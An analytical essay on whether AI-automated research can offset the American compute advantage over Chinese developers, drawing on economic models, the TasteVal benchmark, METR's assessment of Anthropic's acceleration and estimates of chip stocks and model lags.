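NormalCorp is a future frontier developer. AutomatedCorp represents the same developer after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work at that speed.

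Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, even though it has as much compute. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's whole output in a tenth of a year or less. If cutting time, staff and talent slows research that much, adding them should speed it up by a similar factor, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Someone who thinks automation would barely speed up research has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at just today's level.

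One possible explanation is that companies already balance compute and labour. A farmer whose water is in balance with other inputs would lose most of the wheat with 100 times less water but gain little with 100 times more. Greenblatt doubts that AI companies are at such a balance, because the compute they use for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and labour has been useful throughout. A commenter objects that the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow similarly. If that number is the bottleneck, the history is no evidence of what happens when labour grows far more than that number does.

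Greenblatt replies that AutomatedCorp could aim for a training run with about a thousandth of the compute and run many experiments near that size. It would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which may be tolerable for a company moving 20 times as fast. The thought experiment relies on the reader's intuition about SlowCorp, though, and a company that had always worked with slow staff and abundant chips would have learned to automate much of its experimenting.

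Greenblatt's 20-fold guess and the AI Futures Project's 25-fold estimate are close, although one supports an argument for a dramatic acceleration and the other an argument that labour is overrated. At 20 times the usual speed, a developer would make a year of algorithmic progress in under three weeks. Both estimates imply that AI labour could transform research, but also that it is a poor substitute for compute, since a 20- or 25-fold speedup is a small return on so much labour.

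AutomatedCorp uses about a fifth of its compute to run its AI researchers, so a rival with a tenth of the chips that devoted the same share to AI researchers would have a tenth as many.

### Tadepalli's model of research tasks

The formulas so far treat all research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

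Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, instead divides research into tasks and describes AI by two quantities:

- Capability (α) is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency (ν) is how much research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

Multiplying efficiency by the compute that runs the AI researchers gives effective compute (X), measured in human-researcher equivalents. This is narrower than the usual meaning of effective compute, because it covers only inference compute. With L human researchers, a developer that assigns its people and chips as well as possible has this research capacity:

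- If α is at most X ÷ (L + X), capacity = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).
- If α is larger than that, capacity = L + X.

In the first case, humans do only the tasks that AI cannot. In the second, AI can do so many tasks that there is not enough AI labour for all of them, so some humans go back to tasks that AI could have done.

Whitfill and Wu's σ measures how well labour and experiments substitute for each other. Tadepalli instead uses σ to measure how well extra work on one research task makes up for too little on another, and hence how well AI labour replaces human labour. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, borrowed from an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the economy, and allows for values from 0 to 0.83.

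### A worked example

Two hypothetical developers each have one unit of human labour. The first has ten units of effective compute and the second has one. AI can do half the research tasks at both. The table shows what each gains from more compute and from more automation.

| Effective compute | Share of tasks AI does | Research capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4.3 |
| 20 | 50% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 60% | 5.9 |
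| 20 | 60% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.0 |

For the compute-rich developer, doubling compute raises capacity by only about 11%, because its people are the bottleneck and still have to do half of the work themselves. Even unlimited compute would raise capacity only to 5.9. The developer could reach that level with its present chips by automating 60% of the tasks instead of 50%, which would raise capacity by more than a third.

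For the compute-poor developer, by contrast, doubling compute raises capacity by more than a third, while automating more tasks adds nothing because the developer has no spare AI labour to put on them. If American developers resemble the compute-rich developer and Chinese developers the compute-poor one, American developers have most to gain from using AI more effectively, which Chinese developers are said to do well, and Chinese developers have most to gain from more compute, where American developers are said to be ahead.

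Tadepalli does not interpret the automated share of tasks as effective use. In his model, the share depends only on how advanced the technology is, so two developers with the same AI system automate the same tasks. In practice, one developer may hand over far more work than another because it has better tools, cleaner code or managers who trust the results. The share therefore reflects both the quality of the AI system and the developer's organisational skill, and only the second counts as effective use.

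The example also shows that compute and use don't simply multiply, because compute raises research capacity more for a developer that automates more. The compute-rich developer has ten times the effective compute of the other but only about 2.1 times the research capacity. If AI did 90% of the tasks at both, the ratio of their research capacities would be about 5.5.

A compute advantage matters more when AI labour is plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs now. Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of effective compute for each unit of human labour and the follower has 100. If AI can do only half the research tasks, the leader has about 6% more research capacity than the follower.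 If AI can do 99% of them, the leader has about 9.5 times the follower's capacity. On this model, skill at automating research could matter more than chips for some time, but chips would matter more as AI takes over the last human tasks.

### Experiment, inference and training compute

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which he describes as potentially one of the biggest bottlenecks. This is a serious omission for a comparison of developers. He presents his work as a theory of what AI labour can contribute.

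Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, give each kind of compute its own place. In their model, experiment and inference compute both help to produce better algorithms, along with human researchers. Training compute then combines with the algorithms, and with data, to produce a more capable model. Each can become the bottleneck:

| Kind of compute | What happens when it runs short |
|---|---|
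| Experiment | AI researchers produce ideas faster than anyone can test them |
| Inference | The developer cannot run enough copies of its model |
| Training | Better algorithms stop producing much better models |

All three uses draw on the same stock of chips, so a leader with ten times the compute can put more into each. Dividing compute well among them is part of effective use, and a follower may gain a lot from doing so, but its total compute still limits what it can do.

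Company budgets are evidence of which input matters most. If a company spends its research budget as well as possible, an input's share of that budget shows how much research effort would grow with more of that input. For example, if 60% of the budget goes to experiments, 1% more experiments would yield 0.6% more research effort. Outsiders don't know these shares, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on inference compute for research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the best split is changing fast.

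New research also supports the idea that many algorithmic improvements work best in large training runs. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold does not depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the effect with an extreme formula, where capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithm quality. With training compute at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it again to 20 adds nothing. If real research works at all like this, a follower short of chips would also gain less from clever AI researchers than the leader would.

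### Whether an advantage feeds itself

A lead in using AI for research matters far more if better AI produces still better AI without extra chips or people. Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If r is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. They estimate from past data that r is about 1 to 4, but lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because compute was also growing during that period. Researchers could make the easy discoveries at each new scale, and they would lose that source of progress if compute stopped growing.

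Tadepalli finds that capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold research back. If only capability improves, the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. In his central estimate, the return is 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above it. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns against treating that as a probability, since estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

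Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold speed-up from AI, which is about 9% a point when spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The true figure is probably lower, because the engineers' estimate is likely too high and engineering is only part of research. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. Below the 15% threshold, a developer that uses AI better in its research moves faster for as long as it keeps that advantage. Above it, a head start of a few months could keep growing even against a rival with as many chips.

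## How much developers gain from AI in their own research

Published figures for the effect of AI on programming and research range from a 19% slowdown in early 2025 to a twelvefold speed-up in October 2026. AI systems improved a great deal over that period, but much of the range comes from differences in how the effect was measured. Some researchers timed programmers at work, others asked staff for their own estimates, and others compared a company's progress with its progress a year earlier.

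### A test of choosing experiments

AI research involves both writing code and deciding which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests AI models on the decisions alone. In each of eight open-ended tasks, the model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The model under test then decides what to try next. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of processing on one H100 chip and 120 hours in total.

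The tasks are secret so that developers cannot train models on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they did not use. The model being tested is given about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, including Mandarin and Zulu. It has to choose 500 million of them for training a small language model that predicts new text in all nine languages as well as possible.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task with the same chip, time limits and AI programmer, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's compute multiplier is the compute the expert needed to reach a result divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

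Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The models reach an expert's result much sooner than they used to, but their final results are not improving as fast. Measured against the experts' results, the quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months, and the pace did not increase. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI system check 540 final submissions for ideas not already in the literature, and it found none. Like the experts, the models mostly tuned or combined published methods.

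TasteVal is also tidier than real research, because the model gets a reliable score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few for a firm result. Frontier developers also run experiments on far more than one chip, so the figure of 2.3 may not hold at their scale.

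### Trials, surveys and long tasks

TasteVal tests a model working almost alone. Most of the evidence on whether people get more done with AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from mature software projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

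METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but by February 2026 it considered the data unreliable (METR, 2026). A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These programmers probably gain the most from AI, so leaving them out makes it look less useful than it is. The trial doesn't establish how much AI helps programmers now, and such trials get harder to run as the tools improve.

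Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own judgement, which was wrong in the first trial. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. By April 2026 the best models had reached about 17 hours, and the figure was doubling every 129 days, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. It titled another report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A longer horizon lets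 researchers hand over bigger jobs, but it doesn't show how much faster their company makes progress.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research less than twice as fast, though it was less confident of this than before. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was not very informative, because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

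From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

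The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that basis, the AI Futures Project calculates that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

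The estimate surprised several people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt, who proposed the comparison of slow and automated corporations, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The 1.9 figure is uncertain. The speed-up falls to 1.4 if METR adds other companies' models to the trend. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has partly been catching up, but it may be too low if the rivals had tuned their earlier models to these tests. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

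Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal polls, they said they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. Even if the staff were right, the company could not move 12 times as fast on the same chips. If labour and compute are complements, the formula linking them gives only a two- to threefold speed-up for ten times the labour, which is close to METR's estimate.

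Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as the company handed a growing share of AI development to AI, its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding is half of research and the rest has not sped up, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research (the square root of eight). If half the new code is unnecessary, the gain falls to 2 times.

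Anthropic has also divided its development work into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude does. Claude was counted as leading a task if it did most of the task from a general request and a person approved the result. It led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, but had not fully automated any of it. Claude helped produce the ratings, but they matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, compared with 35% for two staff members rating the same task.

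OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mainly measures how long the company's AI agents run, and gives no figure for the overall speed-up. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, they had worked less than one. An agent's workday is not equivalent to a person's, though. Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they had more compute than in 2025.

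### Whether the gains come with the model

To know whether research use can decide a lead, one would ideally compare how much two developers gain from the same models. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI do not allow this, because the companies use different models and count different things. The closest substitute is to change either the model or the way people use it while keeping the other fixed.

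| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 replaced by Opus 5.0 | Tools and budget, on four tasks | Compute multiplier rose from 0.14 to 1.12 | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| Claude Mythos 5 replaced by a better unreleased model | Anthropic's staff | Self-reported productivity doubled | The Indian Express |
| More thinking between experiments | Claude Opus 5.0 | Compute multiplier rose 1.38 times, for 53% more money | Jaffe and Sherburn |
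| One agent did both planning and coding | Claude Opus 4.8 | No clear change in the multiplier, at about half the cost | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| Software reused more of the model's earlier processing | The model | Same results, at about a fifth of the cost of running the planning model | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| Median researcher compared with one at the 90th percentile of use | OpenAI's models and tools | Daily AI use of $600 compared with $7,000 | OpenAI |

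A better model made far more difference than more thinking. The 1.38-fold gain is worth about six weeks of progress at the current rate, and its margin of error (0.86 to 2.18) includes the possibility of no gain. But TasteVal gives every model much the same tools, so it can show only a little of what a well-run organisation might add. A minor software change made it possible to reuse earlier processing, and a company whose engineers overlooked it would pay about five times as much for the same planning.

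The spread within OpenAI suggests that people with the same employer and similar tools use AI very differently. It does not show that the heaviest users gain the most, since some jobs require more agents and people can waste tokens.

Anthropic has hinted that method matters. When it removed evidence from METR's report, its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If the entire gain came from having a better Claude, learning this would help a rival little. But the withheld information may describe a training technique rather than a way of organising work with AI.

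Some of the gain comes from models that rivals cannot use. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and its staff were already using the most capable of them. A rival that organised its work exactly as Anthropic does, but used the best Claude model it could buy, would still have been months behind.

An organisation's skill can make the most difference in how its staff steer AI. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and they often correct agents partway through a task. As models need less correction, the skill of the staff should matter less, and the quality and number of AIs doing research should matter more. An advantage in organisation may therefore be largest now and shrink as very capable AI gets closer.

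If most of the gain comes with the model, developers gain more from AI in their research mainly because they are already ahead. At the current rate of improvement on TasteVal, models seven months apart differ about fivefold in how efficiently they choose experiments. A leader seven months ahead with ten times the compute would have both advantages in its next round of research. The use ratio in the equation for the lead would depend on the size of the lead, so a follower could not improve it separately. Compute and past success would decide most of the outcome, and using AI in research would widen the gap.

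Jaffe and Sherburn also considered whether such an advantage could sustain itself, building on the model of Cunningham and colleagues. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes experiment compute about 15% more productive per point. If AI directed all research, this would make algorithmic progress self-sustaining under most of the assumptions Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If human researchers still took a third of the research budget, progress would be self-sustaining only under the more favourable assumptions. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. No developer has reported full automation, so the second case is closer to the present.

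If the gains depend mostly on organisation, a follower has a real chance of catching up. It can reorganise its teams within months, while its chip supply may take years to grow. It could also copy the leader's working methods as staff change jobs, though the leader could copy the follower's improvements in the same way.

### Chinese developers

METR's assessment and the two companies' own figures cover only American developers, so they don't show whether DeepSeek or Moonshot gains more or less from AI than Anthropic does. TasteVal included Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3, but Jaffe and Sherburn left these Chinese models out of the trend because they were not at the frontier when released. Even if its own models are behind the frontier, a Chinese laboratory could be better than an American one at working with AI.

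Chinese developers also don't have to rely on their own models, since they can reach Claude through resellers. A developer that can use Claude to collect training data can also use it to write code and plan experiments. A developer using a public American model two months behind the best internal one would choose experiments about 1.6 times less efficiently than the leader, compared with five times less efficiently if it used a model seven months behind. Renting the leader's model would therefore give a developer much of the research benefit of having it.

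Chinese developers' access to American models is unreliable, however. American companies ban accounts they trace to Chinese developers, and a laboratory that sends its research code to a rival's model risks revealing its plans. Thousands of agents running through resellers are also much harder to hide than a few programmers asking for help. Chinese developers can avoid these problems by running open-weight models on their own chips, but those models are weaker, and running them leaves fewer chips for experiments.

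### Better experiments in place of chips

Researchers who can tell in advance that an experiment will fail can skip it and save the compute. This is the most direct way effective use of AI can make up for a shortage of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models are getting better at predicting the scores of experiments. On their measure, the best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows.

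In TasteVal, each researcher has one chip and runs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. This may be worth more than doubling the number of chips, which would not halve the time. A larger cluster can run more experiments at once, but researchers still have to wait for one round of results before planning the next.

Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute speeds up research about 1.9 times, which allows a rough comparison between having more compute and using it better. Suppose a follower chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the leader, the margin by which Opus 5.5 beat the experts, and its research sped up by the same factor. The leader would then need about five times the follower's chips to keep pace. This calculation favors the follower because it assumes that only experiments limit the speed of research.

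The follower gets this benefit only if it chooses experiments better than the leader does. If both use Opus 5.5, the follower would need a better method of working with the model, or the leader would have to use it badly.

Making better research choices also takes compute. In TasteVal, an average Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, of which $100 paid for 40 hours on the chip and most of the rest paid for the AI systems' thinking and coding. Extra thinking that saves experiment compute therefore uses some inference compute instead, which a follower short of chips also lacks. A follower gains more from improvements that need no extra processing, such as reusing earlier computation or stopping a failing experiment early. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, human experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at stopping early, because the model often combined several training runs into one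 experiment and rarely abandoned an idea halfway.

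## What the compute gap has produced so far

A follower that chooses experiments well, or trains on a stronger model's outputs, can make up for some of the chips it lacks. Estimating how much requires knowing how many chips it lacks and how far behind its models are. Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from 6:1 to 16:1, mostly because they count different things.

### Counting the chips

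Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and production data to trace where AI chips go, puts 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This ratio of about 7 to 1 is growing. The United States received 60–63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill, an investment publisher that reproduced the yearly figures.

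Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the processing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60% of all the compute ever delivered arrived in the past twelve months, so a country's share of this year's chips soon becomes its share of the total stock.

Counting chips overstates China's share of AI processing capacity. China received 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the capacity, so the average chip that went to China has at most a little over half the capacity of the average chip worldwide.

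The figure by location also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting by owner does not solve this, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists rented chips under the cloud company, not the developer using them. By that count, OpenAI and Anthropic have almost no compute, and Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The count also excludes chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI separately estimates had reached the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by then (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The middle estimate is about a third of China's total compute, and including it would raise the 5% to between 7% and 8%.

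Trade records suggest that smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

In a December 2026 report from the Institute for Progress, Pilz and Khan put the American compute advantage over China at 11 to 1 when chips are counted by location and 8 to 1 when they are counted by the user's home country. Most of the difference presumably comes from Chinese companies renting chips outside China. If the American total were the same in both counts, rented chips would make up just over a quarter of Chinese users' compute, which is close to the institute's separate estimate of nearly a quarter.

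Pilz and Khan find a compute ratio of about 10 to 1 between the five largest developers on each side. This is the most useful figure for judging the lead because these developers build the frontier models, although it combines five companies on each side that do not share their chips.

The ratio is only 6 to 1 in memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read stored data. Chinese chips are weakest at raw calculation. Nvidia's Rubin R200 is 25 times as fast as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at low-precision calculation but has only about five times its memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware. A model has to reread its parameters from memory for each token it writes, so memory bandwidth often limits how fast it runs. China's disadvantage is therefore probably smaller in running models than in training them.

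An older figure of 16 to 1 also comes from the Institute for Progress, but sources describe it differently. ChinaTalk presents it as the ratio between the leading developers' compute, including what the Chinese developers rent. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) calls it an advantage in training compute. 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries as a whole, for which the other estimates are much lower.

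| What the estimate counts | Source | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Compute delivered since 2022, by location | Epoch AI | about 7 to 1 |
| Compute by location | Pilz and Khan | 11 to 1 |
| Compute by the user's home country | Pilz and Khan | 8 to 1 |
| Compute of the five largest developers on each side | Pilz and Khan | about 10 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | Pilz and Khan | 6 to 1 |
| Compute of the leading developers, older estimate | Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk | 16 to 1 |
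| Planned capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | Goldman Sachs, in Heffernan | 7.5 to 1 |

Spending is $764 billion for five American companies and $102 billion for four Chinese ones. It is growing at about the same pace on both sides, by 76% a year in America and by more than 80% in China on some estimates. If the American share of new chips is rising anyway, Chinese companies are probably getting less processing capacity for their money.

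Every count of Chinese compute is partly guesswork because smugglers and their customers don't report their sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two approaches. One adds up every chip that China could have obtained by any route. The other estimates how many chips Chinese companies must have needed to train their models and serve their users. The second can reveal chips that the first misses, but it requires guessing how efficiently the companies use their chips.

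### China's own chips

Chinese chipmakers are selling many more AI chips. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, cite data from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000. Alibaba's chip unit came third with 7% of the market. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether the total included smuggled chips.

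The domestic chips mostly replaced Nvidia's. IDC's figures imply that total shipments rose only about 5% in a year, from 1.9 million to 2 million. Unless the average chip became far more powerful, China's supply of new compute grew much more slowly than the world's.

Broadcom shipped about a million H100s' worth of the chips it makes with Google in the second quarter of 2026 and two million in the third, according to Epoch AI. An H100 does about 2 quadrillion 8-bit calculations a second, and Huawei's Ascend 950DT will do about 1 quadrillion. Even if all the chips Huawei shipped in the first half of the year had been as fast as the 950DT, they would have equalled about 286,000 H100s, less than a third of what Broadcom shipped in the second quarter alone.

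Researchers have disagreed about whether Chinese chips are catching up. Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese hardware had been closing the gap on several measures of processing and data transfer, although Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

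The more recent evidence favours CFR. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia that year, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it could not buy foreign memory. It also estimated that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

### How far behind Chinese models are

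The Chinese lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, according to Epoch AI. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145.1. That put it a little under seven months behind OpenAI's o3, which became publicly available that April and scored 146.8.

Evaluators disagreed in 2026 about whether the gap between Chinese and American models was widening. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier and found the gap widening. DeepSeek had claimed rough parity with the newest American models, but in CAISI's private tests V4 Pro performed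 more like the older GPT-5, though it nearly matched the leaders in mathematics. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and notes that the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, showed a steady gap.

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute put V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed American models. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a gap of six to ten months.

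Part of this disagreement comes from measuring the gap in months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, according to Epoch AI. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking was almost nine points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the top American model. The gap in points hardly changed, but the gap in months shrank because frontier models were gaining points faster, so a shorter gap in months does not necessarily mean that the follower is catching up.

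The smallest published gap comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and choose the better one. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford's finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7% by March 2026, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. These figures are not comparable, because the older ones come from test scores and the 2.7% comes from Arena's ratings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview 1,464. The percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The 39-point difference means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which is also how often they preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller version, GPT-5-mini. Ordinary users' preferences are a poor way to detect differences that matter for expert work.

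Single tests can mislead too. Zhipu reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Noahpinion notes that Mythos was comfortably ahead on other measures. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, significantly weaker at hacking than the newest American models.

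Tom's Hardware reported that by late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so comparing this gap with earlier ones would exaggerate the change. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI report that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware thinks the gap has grown since Fable 5.2 came out.

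| Estimate | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | spring 2026 | about 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, two Chinese open-weight models | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, in Tom's Hardware | autumn 2026 | 6–7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | 6.5 months |

The gap probably narrowed a little until the summer and widened in the autumn, but it stayed within the range of the previous three years. Only models that neither side has released yet could provide evidence of a lasting change. Adding the two months that ChinaTalk allows for models American companies keep in-house gives a true gap of about six to nine months.

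### Converting compute into months

The calculation that turned a tenfold gap into a lag of twelve to thirteen months works for any compute ratio and growth rate:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Under this formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is where the leader was when it had that amount. The faster the frontier grows, the shorter this lag is. The formula assumes that both sides use their chips equally well and that their compute grows at the same rate.

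EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* collects estimates that the compute used for training grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, or about 2.8-fold a year. Together, these imply that effective compute grows 11- to 14-fold a year. Assuming 12-fold growth, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of ln 10 ÷ ln 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

The actual lag is shorter. At 12-fold annual growth, six months of progress equals a 3.5-fold gain and nine months a 6.4-fold gain. A follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute but is only six to nine months behind must therefore be making up a factor of 1.6 (10 ÷ 6.4) to 2.9 (10 ÷ 3.5) by other means, such as distillation, shared ideas or better use of AI.

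This result is sensitive to the growth rate, and estimates of the growth rate vary widely. The table uses a compute ratio of 10 throughout.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Basis | Predicted lag | Factor recovered if the lag is 9 months | Factor recovered if the lag is 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | Chip sales growing 2.5-fold, algorithms 2.8-fold | 14 months | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 9-fold | Leading companies' compute growing threefold, algorithms threefold | 13 months | 1.9 | 3.3 |
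| 12-fold | Illustrative rate | 11 months | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 26-fold | Training compute growing fivefold, algorithms 5.3-fold | 8 months | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 110-fold | Illustrative rate, adjusted for faster progress since 2024 | 6 months | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The 26-fold row combines the fastest growth in training compute with the fast end of the range for algorithms, a doubling every five months. A recovered factor below 1 means the follower gets less out of its chips than the leader does.

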